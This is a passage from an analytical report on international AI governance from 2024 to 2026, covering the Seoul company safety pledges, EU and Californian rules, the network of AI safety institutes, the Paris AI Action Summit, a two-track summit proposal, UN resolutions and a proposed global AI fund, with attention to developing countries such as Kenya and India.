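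The companies' main argument for flexibility is competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others carry on with weaker safeguards. Anthropic said in its earlier policy that it might lower its requirements if rivals lacked equivalent protections, because its own model would then add only a little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own, so the argument really supports a rule that binds all of them at once.

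Companies also cite uncertain science. Cohere left out the risk that models might act autonomously or copy themselves, saying that studies of those dangers were still immature. METR's list includes no explanation from the six companies that have not published a framework.

The clearest gain from the pledges is that nine companies without a detailed public policy in May 2024 now have one that outsiders can read, compare and criticise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that several laboratories have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests, but nobody can say how many of those decisions they would have made without Seoul. The paper also finds that competitive pressure erodes commitments over time.

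### Which promises entered law

When the companies signed, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework much like the one promised in Seoul and a report on each model it releases. It also has less freedom to choose which risks to cover. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the text, it must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

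*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the code, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. So IBM and Mistral, which had not delivered full frameworks under the Seoul pledge, accepted a similar requirement once a regulator backed it. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, but the Act still applies to it. The duties took effect in August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin to demand information or order a model's recall.

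California's law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are harder to violate, unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain.

In January 2025, however, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which revoked earlier orders that established federal safety requirements for AI.

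Developing countries benefit somewhat from these laws without passing their own, because a company that improves its safeguards for Europe or California may well use the same model elsewhere. But European regulators can order changes and receive unpublished documents, while a ministry in Nairobi can read only what the company makes public.

### The network of safety institutes

In their Statement of Intent, the ten leaders said they wanted their institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and make their test methods compatible. Within six months this led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which issued its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which took the first chair. Kenya had not been in the leaders'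 group in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had been in that group but were not founding members of the network.

The members planned to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, they said they would share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development" so that more people could take part in safety science. They qualified the promise with "where appropriate" and did not mention funding.

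#### Kenya's seat and India's own institute

Kenya is the only developing country in the network. It had not signed the leaders' statement that led to the network, and its representative in San Francisco was a diplomat, Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology. This was possible because the network accepts government offices with a mandate for AI safety as well as full institutes. Thigo told the meeting that shared approaches to safety should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, a report for Kenya's state news agency.

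In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, attributes Kenya's seat in the network to a deliberate strategy. Kenya created the envoy's post in March 2024, giving it an official who understood both diplomacy and technology, and launched a national AI strategy a year later. Opoku argues that other African governments lack coordination more than resources. This seems too optimistic as a general explanation, because coordination may win a country an invitation, but the country also needs computing power and trained testers to make full use of it. The article shows convincingly that Kenya has gained diplomatic standing, but it gives no example of a model that Kenya tested or made safer through the network.

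India signed the ministerial statement in Seoul but is not a member of the network, and it is building an institute around its own needs. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes a central hub that works with universities and companies on research based on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and social conditions. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* reports that people consulted on the design agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers and wanted it to be an adviser that industry would trust.

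The government's wider AI programme supports 13 safety projects, according to the Atlantic Council. In one, researchers in Jodhpur are working on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of harmful or incorrect training data from a model without retraining the whole system. The Atlantic Council also found that the institute was absent from early plans for the New Delhi summit. India's approach offers more independence than Kenya's seat, but few developing countries have as many engineers and research universities to carry it out.

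#### A new name and a narrower purpose

American priorities changed with the new administration, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain taking over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The document attributes the new name to changing priorities and the pace of AI development, and presents trusted testing as a way to speed up adoption.

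The network's purpose changed along with its name. Its members had founded it to reduce harm, but they now described its purpose mainly as better measurement. The narrower purpose may have helped keep the network together, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. All ten founding members, including the United States, still belonged when they met in Seoul in July 2026, and Kenya was still the only developing country in the network.

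By then the network had completed its first guide to good practice, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to define the aims of a test, choose suitable benchmarks and draw out a model's full abilities. It also explains how to make results comparable, since two laboratories can get different results for the same model if they use different settings or scoring rules. The network has also run joint tests in several languages.

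Some of this work suits a country without a large AI industry. The French institute advises testers with little money or computing power to start with the decision their work is meant to inform, then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole application rather than the model inside it, which is often the more useful skill for a government that buys AI from abroad. Kenyan officials, for instance, would not need to train a model or see its weights to check whether a health chatbot gives safe answers in Swahili.

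They would still depend on others for the most sensitive work. Canada's institute argues for openness about test methods but would withhold some data on weapons and cyberattacks, because publication could help attackers or let the test questions leak into training data. This precaution is sensible, but it means that countries outside the small group of trusted testers cannot repeat the most important tests. Membership brings Kenya closer to that group, but the mission statement does not entitle it to examine unreleased models. The companies' firmest promise in Seoul to share confidential information covers only "trusted actors", a group the companies largely define.

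## Paris, February 2025: from safety to public interest, and the American and British refusal

In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and ministers had hoped to develop proposals on when a model's risks become severe. France hosted that summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and made safety part of one of its five tracks. The organisers gave more attention to investment, the spread of AI and "public interest AI", meaning AI built mainly to serve society. About twice as many governments signed the final statement as had signed at Bletchley Park, but the United States and Britain refused.

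### How France widened the agenda

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and by "action" it mostly meant adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley, where Britain had capped attendance. The larger attendance made agreement harder but suited France, which wanted to attract investors. President Emmanuel Macron presented France as Europe's leader in AI, announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments and advertised French nuclear power as a ready supply of electricity for data centres.

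India co-chaired the summit, the first time a developing country had helped run one. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, India sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-led the one on global governance with France. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in the working groups from summer 2024.

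| Track | What it covered | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Control of AI by a few companies, scarce data, countries with no say over the systems they use | A global platform for open data, models and tools |
| Future of work | Jobs, training, working conditions, discrimination in hiring | A network of observatories to follow AI's effects on work |
| Innovation and culture | Faster adoption, copyright, reliable news, AI's use of energy | A project to bring AI to more languages, countries and small firms |
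| Trust in AI | Cybersecurity, malicious use, false information, discrimination | Open technical tools, common standards and a review of the companies' safety pledges |
| Global governance | Overlapping initiatives and the countries they leave out | A shared account of what exists and what is missing |

The Paris summit covered the dangers that had filled the Bletchley agenda in its trust track, alongside discrimination and false information. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives for the summit: independent, safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less harm to the environment, and global governance that is effective and inclusive. It presents safety as a quality users should be able to expect and sets no separate objective for the most capable models.

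The public interest track came closest to what developing countries had been asking for. The French organisers wrote of "strong demand" from emerging and developing countries that wanted AI services and skills without giving up their independence. France shared this interest because it also relies on American technology companies, and its own AI companies would gain from a less concentrated market. That made it a more natural ally on access than Britain had been, although French and Senegalese data centres would still compete for the same chips.

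The organisers counted seven countries, including France, that take part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 that take part in none. The governance group was fairly small. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups met over seven months. Their task was to identify points of consensus and map the needs of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics and safety frameworks.

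### What the governments signed

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It is short and, like the earlier declarations, not legally binding. The signatories set out six priorities:

- making AI accessible in order to reduce digital divides;
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
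- helping innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that are good for jobs and growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

#### Access moves to the front

Access comes first on this list. The signatories used stronger words than at Bletchley, stressing the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also favoured open AI models, within each country's own rules, and recognised the African Union's AI strategy among other initiatives. Market concentration, which neither of the earlier summits had made a priority, matters to any country that buys AI from a handful of foreign suppliers.

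The signatories announced one new initiative to widen access, a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. Its founding members would support projects in data, model development, auditing, computing power, talent and financing. This covers most of the AI resources that poorer countries lack, but the signatories set no sum or date and did not oblige anyone to join.

They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI governance, which all UN members had agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. This was probably the most useful sentence in the text for governments that had never been invited to a summit, because every UN member can attend the Dialogue.

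#### Advanced AI nearly disappears

The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They then promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency.

The Paris statement does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it has no term for the most capable models. It also leaves out the proposals on severe risks that ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris, and the first full International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published less than two weeks earlier at the request of many of the same governments.

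The wider agenda only partly explains the statement's narrow treatment of risk. The French organisers had said in their press kit that the summit would address cybersecurity and serious risks from malicious use, so the final statement covers danger more narrowly than they had planned for the trust track. One more sentence could have covered both. Some of that work went into separate agreements, including one on cybersecurity, but not all the governments signed them.

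#### Who signed

The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives 61, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported 60 national governments plus the two unions. The Canadian list is the safest to use because it names every signatory.

Brazil signed the Paris statement, and so did China, which had stayed out of the government texts in Seoul. Seven African states signed, compared with three at Bletchley. But the share of developing countries fell. Eighteen of the 58 signatory states (31%) were low- or middle-income at the time, compared with ten of 28 (36%) at Bletchley. Much of the growth in signatories came from Europe, since all 27 members of the European Union signed individually. Türkiye and the Philippines, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, are not on the Paris list.

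### Why Britain and the United States refused

Twycross (2025), a government minister, explained Britain's refusal in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Britain had agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it, and thought it did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Twycross added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. On the day, Downing Street said the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025).

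Britain's complaint about security fits the text, which says almost nothing on the subject. Its complaint about clarity is harder to accept, because Britain drafted the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries promised to act "as appropriate" and set no deadlines. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing on AI. Britain could also have signed and published its reservations separately. Instead, it stayed out of the widest agreement yet produced by the series of summits it had started.

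The American government gave no official reasons for its refusal. CSIS reports second-hand that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best direct evidence is the speech Vice-President JD Vance gave to the assembled leaders on 11 February.

In his *Remarks* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that AI safety had been the title of a conference "a couple of years ago". He said the United States would keep its AI technology the world's "gold standard" and be the partner of choice for other countries. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that the government would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

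Vance also attacked European internet rules, especially the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece, notes his caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Supporters of lighter regulation saw the speech as a turning point, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it for rejecting the precautionary approach of European law.

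Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead, because large firms can afford lawyers and start-ups cannot. This argument deserves more attention than it received. Many people who distrust those companies would agree with it, and it also applies to a small developer in Lagos or Dhaka who has to comply with rules written for OpenAI. It is a weaker objection to the Seoul commitments, which only concern the makers of the most capable models.

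In the speech, Vance offered other countries, including developing ones, partnership on terms that would keep the most powerful systems in the United States, running on American-designed and American-made chips. A country that accepted could use excellent AI but would have little control over it. He also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies. He was thinking mainly of Europe, but a government in Nairobi or Jakarta that wanted to regulate an American chatbot also had reason to take note, because it had far less economic weight than the EU to resist American pressure.

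Britain and the United States therefore refused for almost opposite reasons. Britain wanted more on security and a clearer plan for global governance, while the United States wanted less international governance. A text strong enough to satisfy Britain might well have pushed the United States further away. However, the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later.

### Money and institutions

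#### Current AI

The main attempt to fund the public interest track is Current AI, a non-profit partnership launched on the second day of the summit with $400 million. Its launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025), names the French government, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic funders, including the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Nine countries are partners, among them Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The partnership planned to work on data, open tools and standards, and ways of auditing AI systems and holding their makers accountable.

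France contributed €100 million to Current AI, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI's 'public option'*. This is less than a thousandth of the €109 billion in investment, including private money, that Macron announced for France at the same summit. The MacArthur Foundation says Current AI aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The first $400 million is substantial for datasets and software but small for hardware. At early 2025 prices, it would have bought 13,000 to 20,000 advanced chips, enough for one large cluster, with nothing left for the building or the electricity.

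Current AI made its first grants in mid-2026, more than a year after its launch. The grants totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the money committed, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline software that keeps Indigenous communities' data inside their territory. Asked whether so little money could make a difference, chief executive Ayah Bdeir said that scale was a measure used by big technology companies and not always the right one.

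Bdeir has a point about language data. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay speakers to record and label a language that no company has considered worth the effort, and the data remain useful for years. Bdeir also worries about consent. Companies have trained models for some Indigenous languages on missionaries' Bible translations without first getting the communities' permission. None of the grant recipients has fully settled who should own the data they collect.

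Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit to develop Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Others can copy the design freely. In July 2026 it introduced Alpha Chat, a chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks from open components. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes several safeguards in the chatbot's design. It does not pose as a person or try to keep people talking, and users can delete all their data with one click. These are modest protections against everyday harms, but they are built into a product that anyone can use, which suggests that safety and access were compatible at least on this small scale.

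Macron said at the launch that Current AI would give many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power, but its first grants mainly support data and tools. A Kenyan laboratory that needs time on a large cluster would still have to find it elsewhere.

#### The coalition on sustainable AI

France, the UN Environment Programme and ITU also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. According to UNEP, it brings together organisations from across the AI supply chain and encourages uses of AI that help the planet, such as cutting carbon emissions. The French organisers had cited forecasts that the AI sector's energy needs would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023. In the statement, governments welcomed a plan to monitor AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, but CSIS found no substantial commitments on the subject. Nobody at the summit agreed to a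 limit on energy or water use, though a country with an overloaded grid would need such a limit before welcoming a large data centre.

#### Two French ideas that went no further

The summit did not adopt two more ambitious French ideas, and neither appears in the statement. One was a "1% AI" scheme, somewhat like a levy, that would have paid for computing power in developing countries. The other was a world AI organisation.

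Current AI is not a substitute for a levy because it depends on what donors choose to give, while a levy brings in money every year and grows with the industry. The amount would depend on what governments taxed, but for scale, 1% of the investment Macron announced in Paris would be about €1.1 billion, roughly eleven times what France gave to Current AI. Understandably, no host pressed for a levy at a meeting designed to attract investors, with an American vice-president in the room who opposed new burdens on technology companies.

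The French government had already retreated from the idea of a world organisation before the summit opened. It wrote in the press kit that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and proposed to coordinate the existing ones, such as the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD. This was realistic, but it meant that the 119 countries the organisers had counted as absent from every major initiative would have to rely on the UN process, which did not yet have a panel or a date for its first Dialogue.

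### A lost chance or a correction

The summit dismayed the people most worried about advanced AI. CSIS reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", and that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign such a vague text. Models had become far more capable since Bletchley, and these critics mainly argued that governments were turning to other subjects just as the danger grew.

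Events around the official sessions support them. Bengio presented his team's findings at a series of side events, some of which dealt with loss of control, but the leaders hardly discussed the subject. Many companies had met the deadline for their safety frameworks, yet none presented its framework at the summit, where they preferred to show new products. The organisers had planned to review these pledges. A public review in front of dozens of heads of state would have taken little effort and might have embarrassed the companies that had published nothing.

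Others thought Paris had corrected a fault in the earlier summits. An analysis carried by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership that helps developing countries with digital trade, called the summit a success, though it conceded that the missing signatures could look like a diplomatic failure. It welcomed the support for open-source models, the attention to development, the larger role for the UN and the end of Bletchley's focus on AI risk. Those who held this view wanted governments to weigh extreme dangers against problems people already had, including lack of access, but did not necessarily think AI harmless.

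The critics and defenders were mostly talking about different parts of the Paris text, and each side was largely right about its own part. The text improved the language on access but left out dangers that the same governments had described in detail nine months earlier. Improving the language on access did not require this omission, since ministers in Seoul had covered both inclusion and severe risks in a single statement. Developing countries also gained nothing from it, because a cyberattack with an advanced model would probably do more damage to a poorly defended hospital network in Dakar than to one in Boston.

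The defenders' case also depends on what governments delivered. Poorer countries might have thought it fair if governments had traded some attention to risk for a large programme of shared computing power. But by mid-2026 these countries had stronger wording, a promise about the UN that has since led to meetings, and $3.2 million in grants.

Some European officials told CSIS that, because there were so few tangible results, they were considering calling for an end to the summits and concentrating on the UN and the Global Partnership on AI instead.

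### A proposal to split the summits in two

On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a plan for continuing the series without letting its scope grow indefinitely. The 30 contributors included Bengio, researchers from Oxford and from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Google DeepMind staff, though they did not necessarily all agree with every recommendation.

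Their starting point is that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable systems, while the UN, the G20 and the OECD already discuss AI in general. They worried that the French approach, with its tracks on work and culture, could draw the summits into quarrels over matters such as social media regulation. But a meeting about danger alone might seem to neglect AI's benefits. Velasco and colleagues therefore proposed two tracks:

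| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | How advanced AI can serve the public interest, and its effects on society |
| Who takes part | A core group of leading AI countries, with the main AI companies, perhaps as observers | A wider set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by the core group |
| Who sets the agenda | The core countries together | The host |
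| Political declarations | The main effort goes here | Other kinds of results remain possible |

Countries would qualify for Track 1 based on their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation of AI. The group would review these criteria from time to time.

The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a troika, so that each host would not have to start afresh. They would work from a multi-year roadmap, much as three successive presidencies of the EU's Council share an 18-month programme. Each host would keep the final say over the results of its own summit. The core countries would choose each host two years ahead, rotating between regions where possible. A small permanent team would keep records, and officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

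Joint planning by South Korea, France and India would have helped in Paris. South Korea could have insisted that the ministers' unfinished work on severe risks stay on the agenda. A year later, India could have asked for France's promises on access to stay there too. Developing countries stand to gain as much from this continuity as anyone.

#### Who would sit where

The difficulty with Track 1 is its proposed membership. Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are the only developing countries on the list, and no member is from Africa or Latin America. Kenya is missing, although it belongs to the network of safety institutes, and so is Brazil.

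The plan's defenders can reply that Track 1 would have been more open than the leaders' groups at Bletchley and Seoul, which consisted of ten rich countries and the EU, because it would have included China and India for the first time. A small group can also agree on more. Velasco and colleagues note that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that cover AI more broadly, and say the summits should include those countries' perspectives and respond to their needs. If the aim is to persuade a few governments to restrain a few companies, it makes sense to start with the governments able to do so.

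This is a good argument for keeping the group small, but it does not justify how the tracks are divided. Some decisions about advanced AI also affect who has access to it. Suppose Track 1 agreed that companies should no longer release the weights of their strongest models. That might be wise, but poorer countries would lose the models they can most easily adapt, and their governments, in Track 2, would have no part in the decision. Track 2 could discuss the benefits of AI, but the countries that control the chips and the models would be meeting separately.

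The hosting rules would deepen the divide. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host, so under the suggested membership no African or Latin American country could hold a summit, despite the aim of rotating between regions. Governments from those regions could not join the troika either. Because political declarations would mostly come from Track 1, promises on access would tend to end up in weaker documents.

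Small changes would meet much of the objection. The African Union, whose Commission signed the Paris statement, could hold a seat in Track 1, as the European Union does in the suggested list. Membership of the safety institutes' network could count as a qualification, which would admit Kenya. Any Track 1 decision that restricts who may obtain a model or a chip could first go to the wider group for comment. This would slow the core group a little, but its members would learn how a restriction affects the countries subject to it.

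## What developing countries asked for elsewhere, 2024 to 2025: the UN, Africa, BRICS and the G20

While the AI summits moved from Bletchley Park to Paris, most developing countries made their case elsewhere, above all at the UN General Assembly, which every member state can attend without an invitation. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, and asked for proposals on how to pay for AI skills and computing power in poorer countries. African and Southeast Asian governments also wrote texts, as did BRICS and the G20, two groups of large economies. None of these texts is legally binding, and the largest sums they mention are still proposals.

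### The American and Chinese resolutions

The American-led resolution, 78/265, began as a draft with 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, Morocco and South Africa but not China or India. By 21 March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, China and 122 other countries had joined as co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records that the American delegate told the Assembly her government had worked on the wording with more than 120 countries.

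China followed with resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted unanimously on 1 July. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it (China Daily, *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits*, 2024).

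| | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Capacity-building |
| Testing | Find and reduce risks before a system goes into use | No specific provision |
| Computing power | Help developing countries use "data and compute resources" | Not named |
| Open-source AI | Study its benefits and risks | Weigh its benefits and risks when expanding its use |
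| Business conditions | Favour innovation and enterprise | Fair, open, inclusive and "non-discriminatory" |

#### What they mean by safety

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), drafted under American leadership, defines such systems by a long list of qualities. They should be reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and should protect privacy and respect human rights, from design to decommissioning. The definition covers only civilian AI.

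The governments also say that developers should look for weaknesses before release, that users and outsiders should be able to report faults and misuse afterwards, and that people harmed by an automated decision should have a way to challenge it. Their firmest request is for states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but nobody checks whether states do this.

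The Assembly's list of risks includes discrimination, false information, invasions of privacy, accidents and malicious use. It omits loss of control, which 28 countries had acknowledged as a risk at Bletchley less than five months earlier. "Safe" at the UN therefore meant something close to "trustworthy", and a government could support safe AI without taking a position on how OpenAI or Google should test their strongest models.

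In the later resolution, China's diplomats reused most of this definition word for word, including the exclusion of military AI, but left out three items, one of which was privacy. The omission probably matters little, because the Assembly reaffirmed the March resolution in the same text. But the later resolution adds almost nothing on how to make a system safe.

#### What they mean by access

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Chinese-led text, covers training in more detail. In it, governments encourage one another to set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, train staff and run courses, taking account of the receiving country's needs and priorities. They also ask UN agencies to give tailored help and the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles developing countries face.

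Only the American text mentions computing power. The Chinese one mentions infrastructure, knowledge and skills, but not the chips and data centres that most poorer countries lack. China was short of advanced chips because of American export controls, which may explain why it did not offer any. It did get the call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" and a line expressing concern that actions contrary to international law could hold back AI. Both passages fit China's complaint about export controls, though neither mentions them.

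The US-led March resolution calls for safety standards that "promote, not hinder" digital development and fair access to its benefits. A developing country's government could cite this against a rule that only large foreign companies could afford to follow.

Both resolutions support technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", a UN phrase meaning that the owner of the technology must consent. In July the Assembly told the Secretary-General to prepare the report on obstacles "within existing resources", meaning without new money.

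### The 118 countries outside the room

The best-known evidence for the complaint about representation comes from a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed in October 2023. For the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they looked at seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles and the G20's, both from 2019;
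- the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention;
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI;
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies;
- the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement.

Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118, or 61% of the UN's members, had joined none.

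| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The figure of seven partly reflects the choice of initiatives. One was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The figure of 118 is much more informative, because it excludes any country that joined even one initiative. The experts left out regional agreements and UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which would have brought in nearly every country. Their count therefore shows who takes part in the smaller groups, and the 118 countries may still have AI policies or belong to other forums.

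The advisory body's table also doesn't measure influence, because it counts a country that signs a finished text the same as the country that drafted it. Okolo and Raji argue that developing countries should help create agreements, instead of attending on the sidelines or signing after others have settled the wording. The gap would be wider if the table counted only countries that helped create the agreements.

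The experts made seven recommendations. Two of them led to the scientific panel and regular policy dialogue that the Assembly created in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The other five were an exchange for technical standards, a framework for training data, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, a network of training centres and a global fund. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported version of the training network, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

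The experts did not ask for a UN agency with inspection powers. They thought the practical obstacles to building large institutions were too great at the time, but said governments might need monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more acute.

### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders accepted part of this programme in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a digital cooperation agreement attached to the UN's Pact for the Future. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the AI provisions. The leaders agreed to start the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, with "balanced geographic representation" on the panel. One developed and one developing country would jointly lead the talks on how the panel and the Dialogue should work. The Paris summit, which India co-chaired, was the first AI summit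 to offer poorer countries that kind of role in drafting.

On access, the leaders listed open models, open training data, affordable computing power, and datasets that represent people in developing countries. This list is more practical than anything in either resolution. But governments only "encourage" partnerships and "promote" cooperation, and they look mainly to companies and philanthropists for the investment.

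The safety provisions are shorter. The leaders called for transparency and "robust human oversight" of AI, and asked standards bodies to develop compatible standards that uphold safety, reliability and human rights. They left testing of the most capable models to the summits and the safety institutes, where most of them were not represented.

### A fund with a target and no money yet

The advisory body had called for a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It wanted to guarantee every country a basic minimum, and thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even rich ones struggle to obtain. The fund would pay for shared computing, datasets and models, as well as testing tools and other safety work, so access and safety would draw on the same budget.

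In the Compact, governments only asked the UN Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", which left open whether there would be a fund. The Secretary-General responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

#### How it would work

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers by their readiness for AI. A tier 0 country has unreliable electricity and internet connections, hardly any AI specialists and no working national strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members. A tier 1 country has some computing equipment in its universities or ministries, runs trials in schools, clinics or farming, and has enough expertise to participate effectively in international talks on AI rules. Tier 4 countries train their own large models.

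The fund would concentrate on moving tier 0 countries to tier 1, because private investors see little prospect of profit there and lenders are hard to find. It would do so in four steps:

1. Governments, foundations and companies pay into a common pool.
2. Countries propose projects, for instance a national AI centre or a training programme, and independent experts assess them.
3. A committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including representatives of the recipients, oversees the spending.
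4. The fund pays grants, some of them only once the country has reached an agreed goal.

The last step copies the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Payment by results reassures donors, but it could penalise governments that have too few trained people to deliver on time.

Guterres suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund, enough to help a first group of countries over two to four years. The UN classes 92 member states as especially vulnerable because they are landlocked, small islands or among the least developed. If the fund divided $3 billion evenly among them, each would get about $33 million. A country that spent it all on advanced chips could buy 1,100 to 1,600 at early 2025 prices. The money would go much further on training, language data and rented computing time.

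#### Where the money would come from

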